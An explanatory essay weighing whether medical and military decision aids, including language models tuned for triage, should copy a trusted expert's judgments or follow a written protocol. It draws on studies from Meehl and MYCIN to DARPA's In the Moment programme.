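# Should high-stakes decision aids copy a trusted expert or follow a protocol?

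## What a decision aid can be built to match

A decision aid is a system that recommends or makes a choice in a particular case, such as which patient a nurse sends through first, which antibiotic a doctor prescribes, or whether a prisoner gets parole. The people who build one have to choose its target, which is the standard they design its answers to match and grade them against. The usual candidates are the judgments of a trusted expert, a written protocol, and outcomes, meaning what later happens to the people concerned. These often favor the same choice, so the target matters mainly when they differ, as in the following invented case.

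A patient comes to a clinic with chest pain. Among patients with the same history, signs and test results, 12% have an emergency such as a heart attack. The clinic must decide whether to refer the patient to an emergency department. Under its protocol, a written rule for a whole class of cases, a patient at 12% risk waits. The clinic's most trusted doctor usually refers such patients. But when reading the same chart on different days, the doctor sends the patient home one time in five, and refers women less often than men at equal risk.

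If the clinic now asks an engineer for an aid that copies this doctor, it could mean copying only the doctor's priorities or copying every pattern in the doctor's decisions. Referring at 12% reflects a priority, because it implies that a missed emergency is a good deal worse than an unnecessary trip to hospital. The doctor also refers women less often than men at equal risk. Nothing about the danger to the patients explains that gap, so it looks like bias, which is error that leans the same way across many cases. The doctor's reversals on the same chart are noise, which is unwanted variation in judgments of the same or equivalent cases. An aid that copied only the priority would refer this patient every time, man or woman, whereas an aid that copied everything would refer the patient about four times in five, and less often if she were a woman.

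The doctor's records do not show whether a decision to send a patient home came from a considered view of the risk, from the patient's sex or from a bad afternoon. Grading an aid by its agreement with the doctor does not remove this ambiguity, though it does penalise copying the noise. On this chart, an aid that always refers will match the doctor's next decision 80% of the time, while one that sends the patient home one time in five at random will match it only 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). Copying the doctor's bias is more worrying because it improves the match.

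A trusted expert who reverses one answer in five is not far from what researchers have measured. Dlugos, Mazwi and colleagues (2025), in *Noise is an underrecognized problem in medical decision making*, review a study in which Rutkow and colleagues asked surgeons about the same 19 test cases twice, some time apart. In 12 of the 19, at least a fifth of the answers changed. The surgeons also disagreed with one another. There were only five cases in which more than 90% of them gave the same opinion about operating. They agreed far more on control cases, so the disagreement lay in the hard cases, where a clinic would most want an aid.

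Noise in expert judgment can come from consistent personal rules as well as random lapses. Dlugos and colleagues imagine a doctor who, after once missing a diagnosis in a farmer, sends every farmer with chest pain for an angiogram (an X-ray of the heart's arteries). They count this as a stable kind of noise because a patient's care depends on which doctor he sees, and they distinguish it from the lapses of a doctor who is tired or running late. Similarly, *Assessing judges' use and awareness of cognitive heuristic decision-making* cites the observation that two judges who each follow a fixed rule of their own will still produce noise between them, even though neither decides at random. A decision aid that copies a single expert will reproduce a rule like the one about farmers, while the lapses tend to average out with enough examples.

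### The data behind each target

To build a decision aid that matches an expert, engineers need records of the expert's judgments and of what the expert saw when making them. They also need cases where the expert judged the same chart twice without noticing, so they can separate the expert's policy from random inconsistency. Ordinary hospital records seldom contain such repeats.

Matching a protocol requires much less than matching an expert. In principle, an engineer can program the written rule without seeing a single patient, but everyone who enters data has to interpret its words the same way, which is harder than it sounds. A protocol also contains priorities, though they may be hard to see. Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) point out in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* that policies for stroke, sepsis and acute cardiac events are designed to accept false alarms in order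 to miss fewer emergencies. In the chest-pain case, the trusted doctor and the people who wrote the protocol may agree entirely about the 12% and differ only over how much a missed emergency matters.

To match an aid to outcomes, someone has to find out what happened to the patients, including those whom the doctor sent home and who never came back. This follow-up supplies a criterion, the fact or standard used to score a judgment. Here the criterion is whether the patient really had an emergency. Without it, nobody could have said that the chance was 12%, or that the women and the men were at equal risk, so nobody could have called the doctor's gap between them a bias. An aid that matches outcomes perfectly gives a correct probability, such as the 12%, but the clinic must still decide how high a probability justifies a referral.

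Some decisions lack a usable criterion. The psychologist Dawes gave the example of graduate admissions in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979). A committee would like to predict something like a student's eventual professional fulfilment, but no good measure of it exists, and nobody could assess it until some twenty years after the doctorate. Similarly, a doctor who chooses one treatment over another never learns how that patient would have done on the alternative. Dlugos and colleagues distinguish predictions, which aim at a true value even if nobody can check it, from evaluations, such as a judge fitting a sentence to a crime, which have no true value to aim at. Bail decisions are easier to score than sentencing because a released defendant either returns to court or does not.

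Even where a criterion exists, it may be another expert's opinion. In the admissions study that Dawes reports, the "outcome" was the faculty's rating of each student. Yamin and colleagues scored language models on emergency triage against the judgments of physicians who had read invented case descriptions. Both criteria are reasonable, but an aid that does well on them has matched the opinions of a group of experts, even if those opinions are called an "outcome".

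### Formulas, expert systems and guidelines

Decision aids were first built to match outcomes. In 1928 the Illinois parole board published a study of 3,000 released prisoners by the sociologist Burgess. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, believe it was the earliest comparison of formal and informal prediction. Burgess took 21 facts about each man, such as his age, crime and previous offences, and counted those that experts considered favourable. Three prison psychiatrists also made forecasts. They were slightly better than the count at predicting who would succeed on parole and markedly worse at predicting who would fail. They also left a sizeable share of the cases undecided, while the count gave a prediction for every man.

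In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, a book that collected the existing studies of whether a clinician or a formula better combines the same facts about a person into a forecast. He counted 16 to 20 relevant studies, depending on how strictly they were selected, and found that the formula did at least as well as the clinicians in all but one (quoted in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*). Grove and Meehl later wrote that the exception rested on inflated statistics and should have counted as a tie.

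Grove and Meehl also report a much larger tally, of 136 studies. The formula was clearly more accurate in 64, the two were about equal in 64, and the clinicians were more accurate in 8. "Clearly" here meant a difference on the order of 60% correct against 50%. In most of the studies, the clinicians had all the information the formula used and more, so the comparison, if anything, favored them. In one older study, a staff conference forecast how patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy, and a staff meeting later judged the results. Grove and Meehl suspect that this arrangement made the staff's forecasts look more accurate. Even so, among the patients who went into remission, a simple rating scale was right for about 90% and the psychiatrists for about 52%.

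This is strong evidence about forecasting when there is an outcome to check forecasts against. It is not evidence about what the clinic should do at 12%, because no study of accuracy can determine how bad a missed emergency is. Psychologists later fitted formulas to an expert's own judgments instead of to outcomes and found that the formula usually predicted outcomes better than the expert did, a result known as judgmental bootstrapping.

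Around 1970, the surgeon Tim de Dombal and his colleagues in Leeds built a system to diagnose sudden abdominal pain. It used Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, to calculate how likely each of seven diagnoses was given the patient's symptoms. The team judged its accuracy against the final diagnosis, usually made at surgery. In a trial on 304 patients, the system was right in 91.8% of cases and the most senior doctor to see the patient was right in 79.6%. The calculation required figures for how often each symptom occurs with each disease, and several researchers at the time thought that asking doctors for these figures could save the work of a survey. Hasman, in *Computer-Aided Diagnosis of Abdominal Pain* (1999), reports that when the Leeds team used clinicians' estimates instead of counts from real patients, the system's performance fell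 significantly. This tested how well doctors know the frequencies, and a doctor may decide well without being able to state them.

Hasman also reports that the Leeds team left out items in the patient's history and examination that clinicians interpreted quite differently, and defined the rest precisely. Hasman adds that moving the system to other hospitals required care, because a hospital with a different referral policy receives patients with a different mix of diseases. Frequencies gathered from patients in one place can mislead in another, just as one doctor's habits can.

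Developers of expert systems in the 1970s modelled them on specialists. INTERNIST-I, at the University of Pittsburgh, was meant to capture the diagnostic skill of one physician, Jack Myers, the chairman of internal medicine there. MYCIN, the best known of these systems, came from Stanford and recommended drugs for serious infections. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments* describes how its developers modelled it on infectious-disease consultants. At regular meetings, two physicians, Stanley Cohen and Stanton Axline, stated rules of the form "if there is evidence that A and B are true, conclude there is evidence that C is true". Edward Shortliffe, then a medical student, put the rules into a working program so that the physicians could see what the rules led to and raise objections. The program started from a question, such as which organism was responsible, and worked backwards through the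 rules to find which facts about the patient it needed. The developers called the process of getting an expert's knowledge into a program "knowledge engineering".

A decision aid built from rules a doctor dictates copies different things from one that learns from records. A doctor is unlikely to dictate "send one in five home" or "refer fewer women", so the rules leave out noise and may leave out a bias the doctor is unaware of. But the program follows the doctor's account of the practice, which may be wrong.

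MYCIN's evaluation shows how much a decision aid's apparent advantage over experts can depend on the measure used. In *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979) took ten difficult cases of meningitis and collected ten prescriptions for each: MYCIN's, those of five Stanford faculty specialists, a fellow, a resident and a medical student, and the treatment the patient actually received. Eight specialists from other institutions then rated all hundred without knowing who had written them or that a computer was involved. They found 65% of MYCIN's prescriptions acceptable, against an average of 55.5% for the faculty and 30% for the student. Yu and colleagues also checked whether the drugs in each prescription would have worked on the organism that turned out to be responsible. By that test MYCIN had no failures in ten cases, and neither did three of the five faculty specialists,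 all of whom the raters had marked below MYCIN.

The two measures also gave different results in three cases where MYCIN chose penicillin. Penicillin would have covered the organism, but at least half of the raters rejected it, generally because they preferred a combination of drugs until the organism was identified. Their view is defensible, since a doctor who does not yet know the organism has reason to guard against several, and a narrow choice that happens to work is still a gamble. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that ten cases are too few to rank prescribers with any confidence, but the cases do show that the same advice could pass when scored by outcome and fail when scored by expert opinion.

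Hospitals have also used aids that follow written guidelines. Hasman describes one from the 1990s, by Vissers and colleagues, that gave emergency department residents the treatment protocol for simple fractures. The researchers judged the aid by whether residents kept to the protocol more closely when they had the system. Before consulting it, the residents were more than 90% confident in their diagnoses, but fewer than 60% of those diagnoses were correct. Hasman concluded that doctors do not look up a decision they already feel sure about, however good the protocol.

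### Language models and the choice of target

In each of these projects, the method determined the target. The Leeds team had to gather patient records and the Stanford team had to attend the meetings, and neither could have switched targets without starting more or less from scratch. With a language model, a program that produces text after training on a great deal of it, users can give the same model a different target by rewording its instructions.

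Researchers have matched language models to chosen decision-making tendencies in medical triage. *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (2024) presents triage scenarios that often have no right answer. Each option reflects a high or low degree of some tendency, such as risk aversion, and the model has to pick the option that fits the tendency its users have asked for. *ALIGN* (2025) uses similar scenarios with six tendencies, including "protocol focus", fairness and moral desert. In one example, a thief and the person who tried to stop the thief are both injured, the thief more seriously. With no special instruction, the model chose to treat the thief first. When instructed to give weight to moral desert, it chose to treat the other person first.

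A decision aid can be built to match outcomes in the same way. Yamin and colleagues asked models only for the probability that a patient needed emergency care, which a hospital could check against follow-up. In separate queries they asked for a recommendation, sometimes stating in ordinary words how many times worse a missed emergency is than an unnecessary referral. The more capable models generally shifted their recommendations in the direction requested, though some shifted less than asked. For the patient with chest pain, whose probability is 12%, a model that applies the ratio consistently will recommend referral if a missed emergency counts as ten times worse, but waiting if it counts as five times worse.

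When Yamin and colleagues gave no such instruction, the models' recommendations still implied a ratio, which varied between models and between settings of the same model. A clinic that installs a model without naming a target therefore still gets a set of priorities, which may not match those of its trusted doctor or its protocol.

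## The case for copying a trusted expert

A decision aid will have priorities whether or not anyone chooses them, so a hospital or an army has reason to copy the priorities of someone it already trusts. The fullest statement of this position is *In the Moment* (2022), a call for research proposals from the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military. DARPA wanted software that could carry out combat triage, deciding whom to treat first and with what supplies, with no human checking each decision.

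Engineers usually show that a system deserves trust by running it on cases with known answers and reporting how often it is right. This works for recognising objects in photographs, because people agree about what the photographs show. DARPA argues that it doesn't work in what it calls difficult domains, where trusted decision-makers often disagree, no right answer exists, and time, supplies and information are short. Without right answers, there is no error rate to report, so trust needs another basis. DARPA proposes to build aids with the same traits as the people soldiers already trust, such as their tolerance for risk.

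One of DARPA's examples is a combat support hospital commanded by a colonel who is a trauma surgeon. The colonel would probably have to answer for every decision made there, including a machine's. DARPA reasons that the colonel will hand decisions over only if the machine makes them much as the colonel would. This argument does not depend on the colonel being the best surgeon available. An equally good surgeon might rank the patients differently, but the colonel would still have to answer for the result.

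DARPA's other example concerns small units whose members have little medical training. The aid would follow a group of carefully chosen experts, and the whole force would use it. The experts would not have to agree. In the programme's first phase, an aid had to match the largest cluster of similar decision-makers in the group, and DARPA expected evaluation groups of perhaps three to five people. The largest cluster in a group that size could be two people, so the aid's decisions depend heavily on who picked the group.

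DARPA also wanted aids whose priorities a commander could change. Developers can fix a self-driving car's risk tolerance during training because the rules of the road change little from day to day, but rules of engagement and a commander's intentions differ between situations and can shift during one.

The argument is weakest where it infers from expert disagreement that there is no right answer. If two surgeons disagree about whether a casualty will survive another hour without blood, one of them is wrong. But even if they agree on everyone's odds, they may disagree about whether to give the last of the blood to the worst-hurt casualty or use it to save two people with lighter wounds, and no later fact will settle that. DARPA's account of difficult decisions covers both uncertainty about what will happen and uncertainty about how to value it, and Phillips, Tanaka and Woods observe that experts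 may disagree even on whether a best set of triage decisions exists. Copying a trusted person is a reasonable way to decide who gets the blood, but a poor way to estimate who will survive the hour, because that person may be mistaken.

### Cues that no protocol lists

Copying an expert may also capture tacit knowledge, which people use but cannot fully put into words. An experienced nurse may send a patient through because of his colour, or because he has stopped complaining. If the protocol doesn't list those cues, an aid that follows it will ignore them, while an aid that learns from the nurse's decisions might use them.

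Rauch and Molineaux note in *Role-Based Ethics for Decision-Maker Alignment* that guidelines may not cover every condition, and that the best treatment on paper may be unattainable in the field. Experts then depart from the textbook and make choices that fit the circumstances and resemble what worked before. Rush, Lauria and colleagues (2024) go further in *Limitations of Triage in Military Mass Casualty Response* and hypothesise that formal triage systems are too complex for mass casualties in combat, and that medics get too little training in them. If they are right, better training or a simpler protocol might help as much as copying an expert.

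A protocol can also miss much of the work that comes before a decision. *Situated Action in Pre-Hospital Critical Care Dispatch* (2026) is a study of the specialists who decide when to send a critical care team to an emergency. They first take many steps to gather information and pick candidate cases out of the bulk of incoming calls, often very rapidly. A rule about when to send the team would leave out how they spot those cases.

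Tacit knowledge supports copying an expert only to the extent that the copy can detect the cues that the expert responds to. If an engineer records only a patient's age, pulse and wound, the copy cannot reproduce a nurse's response to the patient's colour. DARPA's In the Moment programme does not try to reproduce such responses. DARPA excluded research on sensing and had its evaluators give each algorithm the facts of the scenario in machine-readable form. The programme copies an expert's priorities, but its algorithms were to take their medical knowledge from documents such as the military's handbook on combat casualty care, the same sort of written guidance that a protocol would use.

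### How In the Moment captures a decision-maker

Expert capture means recording how a particular expert decides so that a system can decide the same way. Here it begins with a list of what DARPA calls key decision-maker attributes, which are measurable tendencies on which competent experts differ. *Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness* (Cohn, Bixler and colleagues, 2025) describes the work of a team at the contractor Soar Technology and the University of Massachusetts Lowell that came to concentrate on two attributes. One is how strongly a medic favours saving the most lives over treating the worst-hurt casualty. The other is how strongly a medic favours patients who are likely to function well afterwards.

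The programme's evaluation team later used four other attributes. McVay, de Visser and colleagues list them in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*: attention to whether a patient was to blame for the situation, preference for the medic's own unit, concern for the medic's own safety, and readiness to leave current patients and search for more. Whether an aid should favour a medic's own unit is a separate question from whether it can. The list in *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* includes protocol focus, a tendency to stick to the rules even when this seems to waste time or effort. An aid that copied a medic with a strong protocol focus would mostly follow the protocol, so it would matter little whether the aid was designed to copy the medic or follow the protocol.

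An attribute must be fairly stable to be copied. Cohn and colleagues imagine a medic who first treats the casualties with the best odds and then, once enough of them are safe, turns to the most critical. They count this as one stable preference, expressed differently as circumstances change. They may be right, but almost any change in behaviour could count as a response to circumstances, so a claim of stability is hard to test.

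Researchers measure an attribute with probes, which are questions that describe a situation and usually force a choice. In one of the team's probes, a medic faces two casualties and must pick one of five courses of action. Medics who favour saving the most lives tend to pick the casualty more likely to survive, and those at the other end of the scale pick the more critical one. In an early study, ten people, some of them laypeople, worked through three scenarios like this, and experts scored each answer on three attributes. The answers fell into distinct clusters, which is encouraging, but one round of answers does not show that people would answer the same way a month later.

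Each answer gives a value on the attribute, and the team turns a person's values into a probability distribution. They use kernel density estimation, which places a small smooth hump over each answer and adds the humps together. The curve is high at the levels where the person often acts and low elsewhere. The team had tried a single number as the target, but alignment scores bunched between about 0.3 and 0.5 out of 1, even for aids whose decisions they had crafted to match perfectly.

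Cohn and colleagues estimate that an accurate profile takes 30 to 50 probes per person per scenario, but they used far fewer. A trial with 32 medics, doctors, nurses and paramedics had about 12 probes per attribute, which the team later judged too few for a detailed curve. The main study came afterwards and had six per scenario. With six answers, the shape of the curve depends heavily on how wide the analyst makes the humps.

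The team later used calibration to learn more from a few answers. A larger group answered simple trade-off questions and realistic scenarios, and the researchers used their answers to work out how likely a person at each level of an attribute is to make each choice. They could then estimate a new person's level from a handful of choices, much as an examiner can place a student from a few questions of known difficulty. Cohn and colleagues report that this gave more accurate profiles than fixed scores assigned by experts, and alignment scores that better predicted whom people would trust.

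### What the alignment score rewards

The alignment score measures how closely an aid's choices match one person's measured tendencies. Cohn and colleagues calculate it from the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. Call the expert's distribution P and the aid's Q, and let M be their average, (P + Q)/2. Then

JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ P(x) log₂[P(x)/M(x)] + ½ Σ Q(x) log₂[Q(x)/M(x)]

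where the sums run over the levels x of the attribute, and a level with zero probability adds nothing to its sum. The divergence is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap at all. Subtracting it from 1 gives a score on the scale that DARPA had in mind, from 0 for no alignment to 1 for full alignment.

For example, the trusted doctor refers the patient with chest pain four times in five. Referring counts as high caution and sending home as low caution, so P is 0.8 and 0.2. An aid that always refers has a Q of 1 and 0, so M is 0.9 and 0.1. The divergence is ½(0.8 log₂(0.8/0.9) + 0.2 log₂(0.2/0.1)) + ½ log₂(1/0.9), or about 0.11, which gives a score of 0.89. The table compares this aid with three others.

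| Aid | Divergence | Alignment score | Chance of matching the doctor's next decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refers at random, four times in five | 0.00 | 1.00 | 68% |
| Tosses a coin | 0.07 | 0.93 | 50% |
| Always refers | 0.11 | 0.89 | 80% |
| Never refers | 0.61 | 0.39 | 20% |

Grading an aid on how closely it matches the distribution of the doctor's decisions rewards it for copying the doctor's lapses. The aid that copies the doctor's random variation gets a perfect score, and even the aid that tosses a coin scores higher than the one that always refers, although the one that always refers agrees with the doctor most often.

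Cohn and colleagues keep the spread because their probes describe different situations, and a medic who usually tries to save the most lives may have good grounds for an exception that an average would hide. But the curve records only how often the medic acts at each level, not in which cases, so an aid could match it and still make exceptions for the wrong patients. DARPA had anticipated this problem and asked that an aid show the same attributes as the trusted human in the same contexts. Checking that requires comparing decisions case by case.

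### Tuning an aid to a profile

The simplest way to tune an aid is to tell a language model what to value. In *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers*, researchers wrote a high and a low description of each of six attributes and put the relevant one in the model's instructions. Because a model's answers vary, they also asked each question ten times, five with the high description and five with the low. If they wanted high fairness, an answer counted for a choice when given under the high description and against it when given under the low one.

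They tested this on 62 scenarios, scoring how often the model picked the option that fitted the target. A model that ignored its instructions would average 50% over the high and low targets, because nearly every choice suits one or the other. The best model, a version of Llama 2, reached 83% on high targets and 86% on low ones, while Falcon, a smaller model, scored slightly below 50% on both. These results are from 2024 and the models are long out of date, but *DecisionFlow* (2025) tests a later method on the same six attributes.

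The figures also depend on who decided what counts as high fairness. Each scenario's writer labelled the options, and at least one other researcher reviewed the labels. A score of 86% therefore measures how closely a model matched the researchers' reading of the attribute, and nobody had checked whether any particular medic would have made those choices.

Another drawback of prompting is that the model's own leanings interfere with it. In *Steerable Pluralism*, Adams, Hu and colleagues (2025) found that models prompted to act at the low end of every attribute still tended to drift towards the high end. In their alternative, few-shot comparative regression, the model scores the options instead of choosing between them. It reads the definition of an attribute and five similar scenarios with known scores, then scores all the options in the new scenario side by side. Ordinary arithmetic picks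 the option whose scores are closest to the target.

Suppose a medic's profile is 0.9 for saving the most lives and 0.2 for attention to blame. The model scores one option at 0.8 and 0.3 and another at 1.0 and 0.9. Their distances from the profile are about 0.14 and 0.71, so the aid picks the first option, which is closer. A reviewer can inspect every score and give the aid a new profile without running the model again.

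Adams and colleagues tested the method on two sets of questions unrelated to triage, one about moral choices and one about the qualities of a good chatbot reply. The method picked the option closest to the target about 58% to 68% of the time, against 52% to 57% for prompting. Choosing at random would have done only slightly worse than prompting, so both methods still often miss the closest option when targets are finely graded and have several attributes. The larger of the two Llama models they compared did much better than the smaller one on the chatbot replies but hardly better on the moral choices.

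Kitware, the company behind both methods, also applied the regression method to battlefield triage. In an example from *Large Language Model Regression for Fine-grained and Aligned Decision-Making in Medical Triage* (Adams, Veenhuis and colleagues, 2025), a medic must choose between treating a soldier from the medic's own unit and treating an enemy fighter. The model gives treating the soldier a score of 100 for favouring one's own side, and treating the enemy a score of 0. With a target of 90, the aid chooses the soldier. Without a target, the same model chooses the enemy, and its explanation cites the rules of engagement. Across the targets, the method improved alignment scores by 31% on average. This score is 1 minus the gap between the target and the average value of the aid's choices, so it doesn't measure how much those choices vary.

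Picking the closest option can turn a mild tendency into a fixed rule. In the soldier's case, a target of 60 would have produced the same choice as a target of 90, because 100 is still closer than 0. An aid tuned to a medic who leans only slightly towards comrades would therefore select the comrade in every such pair. This removes random inconsistency in the medic's choices, along with any exceptions the medic would have made deliberately.

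A different approach keeps the expert's past decisions and looks up the most relevant ones. Molineaux, Weber and colleagues used this approach in *Aligning to Human Decision-Makers in Military Medical Triage* (2024), and *Algorithmic Decision-Making in Difficult Scenarios*, by Rauch, Addison and colleagues, explains how such a system works. For each new casualty, the system finds similar earlier cases and adapts what the decision-maker did in them. It simulates what might happen after each possible action. It then sets out the factors for and against each decision, weights them using the decision-maker's inferred priorities from earlier choices, and picks the decision whose justification best fits that person.

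Rauch and colleagues describe the design but don't report how well it matches a target. Cohn and colleagues, who used a retrieval system from Molineaux's team in their experiments, say only that the builders checked that each version acted at its intended level. In principle, retrieval has the best chance of preserving tacit knowledge, because a past case can record an exception that no attribute describes, but only if the record includes whatever prompted the exception. As a safeguard, Rauch and Molineaux add a framework that checks an aid's decisions against formal guidelines but allows departures that resemble justified ones in earlier cases.

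The programme's later results come closer to copying an actual person. McVay and colleagues report that tuned aids matched their targets significantly better than untuned aids on each of the four attributes tested, and also when the target was a real participant's profile across all four. This is a weak test, because an untuned aid has no information about the target, but the result held for more than one language model. In a separate virtual reality exercise, where people could move and act freely, participants' attribute scores predicted the order in which they treated casualties and whom they evacuated, which is good evidence that the probes measure more than how people answer them.

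### Learning from one doctor's examples

In all of these tests except retrieval, someone had already worked out what the expert cared about and stated it as a target. A hospital might prefer to have a model infer this from the expert's decisions. Kohane (2024), in *Systematic Characterization of the Effectiveness of Alignment in Large Language Models*, tested this approach with himself as the expert. For 200 pairs of invented patients, he chose which of the two a doctor with one free appointment the next day should see. Three language models judged the same pairs three times each, then tried again after being shown his decisions on 100 other pairs.

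Kohane measured agreement with kappa, a statistic that is 0 when two judges agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. The table shows each model's average kappa before and after it was given the examples.

| Model | Agreement with Kohane, all pairs | Agreement with Kohane, hard pairs | Agreement between the model's own runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.17 → 0.26 | 0.01 → 0.11 | −0.14 → 0.19 |
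| Gemini Advanced | 0.23 → 0.14 | 0.06 → −0.02 | 0.26 → 0.01 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.17 → 0.05 | 0.11 → 0.07 | 0.09 → −0.16 |

Only GPT-4o moved towards the expert, while the other two models moved away, and GPT-4o's gain of 0.09 is smaller than the spread between its own runs. Some of the low agreement comes from the models' inconsistency, since each model's repeated answers barely matched. The expert's own inconsistency may also contribute. If a doctor gave his less usual answer one time in five on every pair, and his usual answers were split evenly between the two options, he would score only about 0.36 against himself.

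The models did better when the pattern was plain. Kohane drew patients from three groups that clearly differed in severity and asked the models for 20 comparisons. Claude agreed with him perfectly without any examples, and 81 examples raised GPT-4o's score from 0.60 to 0.83. He then changed the standard to put anyone with eye pain first, and changed the examples to match. Claude scored 0.31 before and after seeing them, Gemini rose from 0.01 to 0.08, and GPT-4o fell from 0.25 to 0.17.

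The eye-pain test matters most for the case for copying, because copying a particular expert is useful only where he would decide differently from the model. On those decisions, the examples barely helped. The models tested are long out of date, and a current one might well spot a rule about eye pain. But even a model that was perfect at finding patterns would need enough examples to tell a doctor's rule from a coincidence.

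### Named doctors, and the move to cybersecurity

Kohane's models copied a named doctor, as INTERNIST-I had copied Jack Myers. The In the Moment teams instead draw their profiles from study participants. A related British effort also focuses on values more than individuals. UK Defence Journal's *AI tested to support battlefield medical decisions* reports on trials of whether people are more willing to delegate triage to AI when it is aligned with human values. The trials involved a specialist from the government's defence laboratory, and the researchers were still analysing the results.

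A fielded version of In the Moment would need a particular person to copy, such as the hospital's colonel. DARPA pictured the colonel answering questions before deployment while engineers tuned the aid to the answers. Answering 30 to 50 questions per scenario would be a substantial demand on a busy surgeon, and a new commander would have to repeat the process.

DARPA planned to attempt this kind of individual match in the programme's second phase, while also moving from small-unit triage to mass casualties. It expected one person to be harder to match than a group, because one person's answers vary less and so leave a narrower range of answers to match. The second phase began in April 2025, according to Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action*, and has extended the company's work to cybersecurity, where decisions trade off confidentiality, integrity and availability. For example, shutting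 down an infected server may protect the data on it but cut off everyone who needs it.

Kitware is testing automated defenders in simulated networks. Because several attributes can now conflict, it has also added a step that predicts which of them are relevant to each decision. The new domain fits DARPA's premise less well than triage does, because defenders can often find out afterwards whether an attack got through, so some of their disagreements have right answers. How much disruption to accept for a given gain in security depends on priorities, and a trusted colleague's view could still serve as the target for that decision.

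The choice of attributes is still open. DARPA's *HR0011SB20254-10 Predictive Architectures for Decision-Making (PPADM) Frequently Asked Questions* (2025), published for small companies bidding on a follow-on project, states that "we need to understand what to align to". It asks bidders for new ways to characterise people and to identify the attributes that predict whom they will trust.

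## The case for holding the aid to a protocol

People who would rather hold an aid to a protocol think a patient's treatment should depend on the patient's condition, not on who is in charge that day. DARPA's colonel has good reason to want a machine that decides as the colonel would, but the casualties have less reason to want one, since they did not choose whose hospital they were taken to and another commander might rank them differently.

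Alan Morris, an intensive-care physician in Utah, has argued for protocols for decades and has built software that applies them. In *Enabling a learning healthcare system with automated computer protocols*, Morris, Stagg and colleagues call a decision replicable when different clinicians with the same information about a patient would all reach it and act on it. They blame much of the variation in care on aids that lack detail, because clinicians then fill in the missing logic differently. The trusted doctor in the chest-pain clinic fails the test of replicability even when compared only with their own decisions, having sent the same patient home one time in five.

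A written rule is also easier to inspect and correct. The imaginary doctor who sends every farmer for an angiogram could do so for years, because the habit shows up only when someone compares many of the doctor's patients. If the habit were a line in a protocol, a colleague could object on first reading, and deleting the line would end the practice everywhere the protocol is used. Protocols can contain biases too, but people can read the wording and challenge it.

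A protocol can draw on far more evidence than one expert can gather in a career. Suppose a new treatment cuts deaths from 20% to 15%. By the usual statistical standards, a trial needs about 900 patients on each treatment to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A doctor who saw one such patient a week would need about 35 years to treat all 1,800, and would have to choose each patient's treatment at random.

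Patients and managers can also hold people to a protocol. An inspector can compare a chart with the rule and see whether staff followed it. If the aid copied the colonel, the inspector could check only whether it ranked patients as the colonel would, which wouldn't help a patient the colonel would have ranked wrongly.

If the clinic's threshold is wrong, though, consistency means applying the error to every patient, whereas inconsistent doctors would get some cases right by chance.

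### From a written rule to software

Most written protocols are too vague to run as software. In *Development and implementation of explicit computerized protocols for mechanical ventilation in children*, Jouvet, Hernert and Wysocki (2011) distinguish an ordinary protocol, which clinicians may apply differently, from an explicit one, which is detailed enough that they would all carry out the same instruction. Explicit protocols quickly become too complicated to run without a computer.

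Their example is a rule for patients on a ventilator, a machine that supports or takes over breathing: if oxygen saturation is below 88%, increase the oxygen by 10%. A sensor on the skin estimates saturation, the share of the blood's haemoglobin that is carrying oxygen. "The oxygen" is the percentage of oxygen in the gas the ventilator delivers.

If a patient's saturation is 86% on 40% oxygen, the rule applies, but a programmer has to decide what "by 10%" means. Ten percentage points would raise the oxygen to 50%, while a tenth of its present value would raise it only to 44%. An experienced nurse would assume the first without noticing the ambiguity. The programmer must also specify how long to wait before the next increase, and what to do if saturation is still low on 100% oxygen. A sensor that slips may show a fall that never happened, so the software has to discard false readings before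 it applies any rule.

An open-loop system displays the figure of 50% on a screen for someone to accept or refuse, while in a closed-loop system the ventilator makes the change itself. Developers usually begin with an open loop and close it after extensive testing, adding rules that interrupt the program when, for example, readings are missing. Jouvet and colleagues wanted developers to study every refusal because it might reveal a fault in the rule, but the commercial systems they reviewed did not record refusals.

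Even a rule this simple reflects priorities. Jouvet and colleagues describe a trial in which preterm infants spent one day with caregivers adjusting their oxygen and one day with a machine doing it, in random order. The machine kept saturation in the intended range more of the time and above it less of the time, but produced more episodes of saturation between 80% and 86%. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much worse low oxygen is than high oxygen, and whoever writes the rule has to decide that.

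With a language model, nobody has to turn the rule into code. *Grounding Large Language Models in Clinical Evidence* (Lewis, Thio and colleagues, 2025) presents a system for querying the guidelines of NICE, which issues clinical guidance for England's health service. The system uses retrieval-augmented generation. Engineers typically divide the guidelines into passages and store a list of numbers representing the meaning of each. When a clinician asks a question, the system finds the passages closest to it in meaning and gives them to the model, which writes an answer from them.

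Suppose a nurse types that a patient on 40% oxygen has dropped to 86% saturation and asks what to do. The system should find the rule to raise oxygen by 10 percentage points and recommend 50%. But it might retrieve a passage meant for other patients, such as those with chronic lung disease, many of whom need a lower saturation target. It might find the right passage but misread the increase as a tenth of the current setting and recommend 44%. It might also give different answers when nurses word the same question differently, and the hospital would lose the consistency it wanted from a protocol.

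Language models are better at recognising clinical guidelines than at following them. *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence* (2026) takes guideline recommendations and builds a conversation of several turns around each. A model's reply counts as adherent if it is consistent with the recommendation. GPT-5 had the highest adherence score, at 63%, while the lowest score any model got for detecting the guideline content in a conversation was 71%. Every model's adherence varied markedly across 24 medical specialties.

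OpenAI has since released much stronger models, which may follow guidelines more often. Retrieval should also help, though more with finding the right text than with applying it, which was the harder step. Ordinary code is safer for a rule as simple as the one about oxygen, because it always gives the same answer for the same readings. A language model is more useful when the relevant facts are buried in pages of notes.

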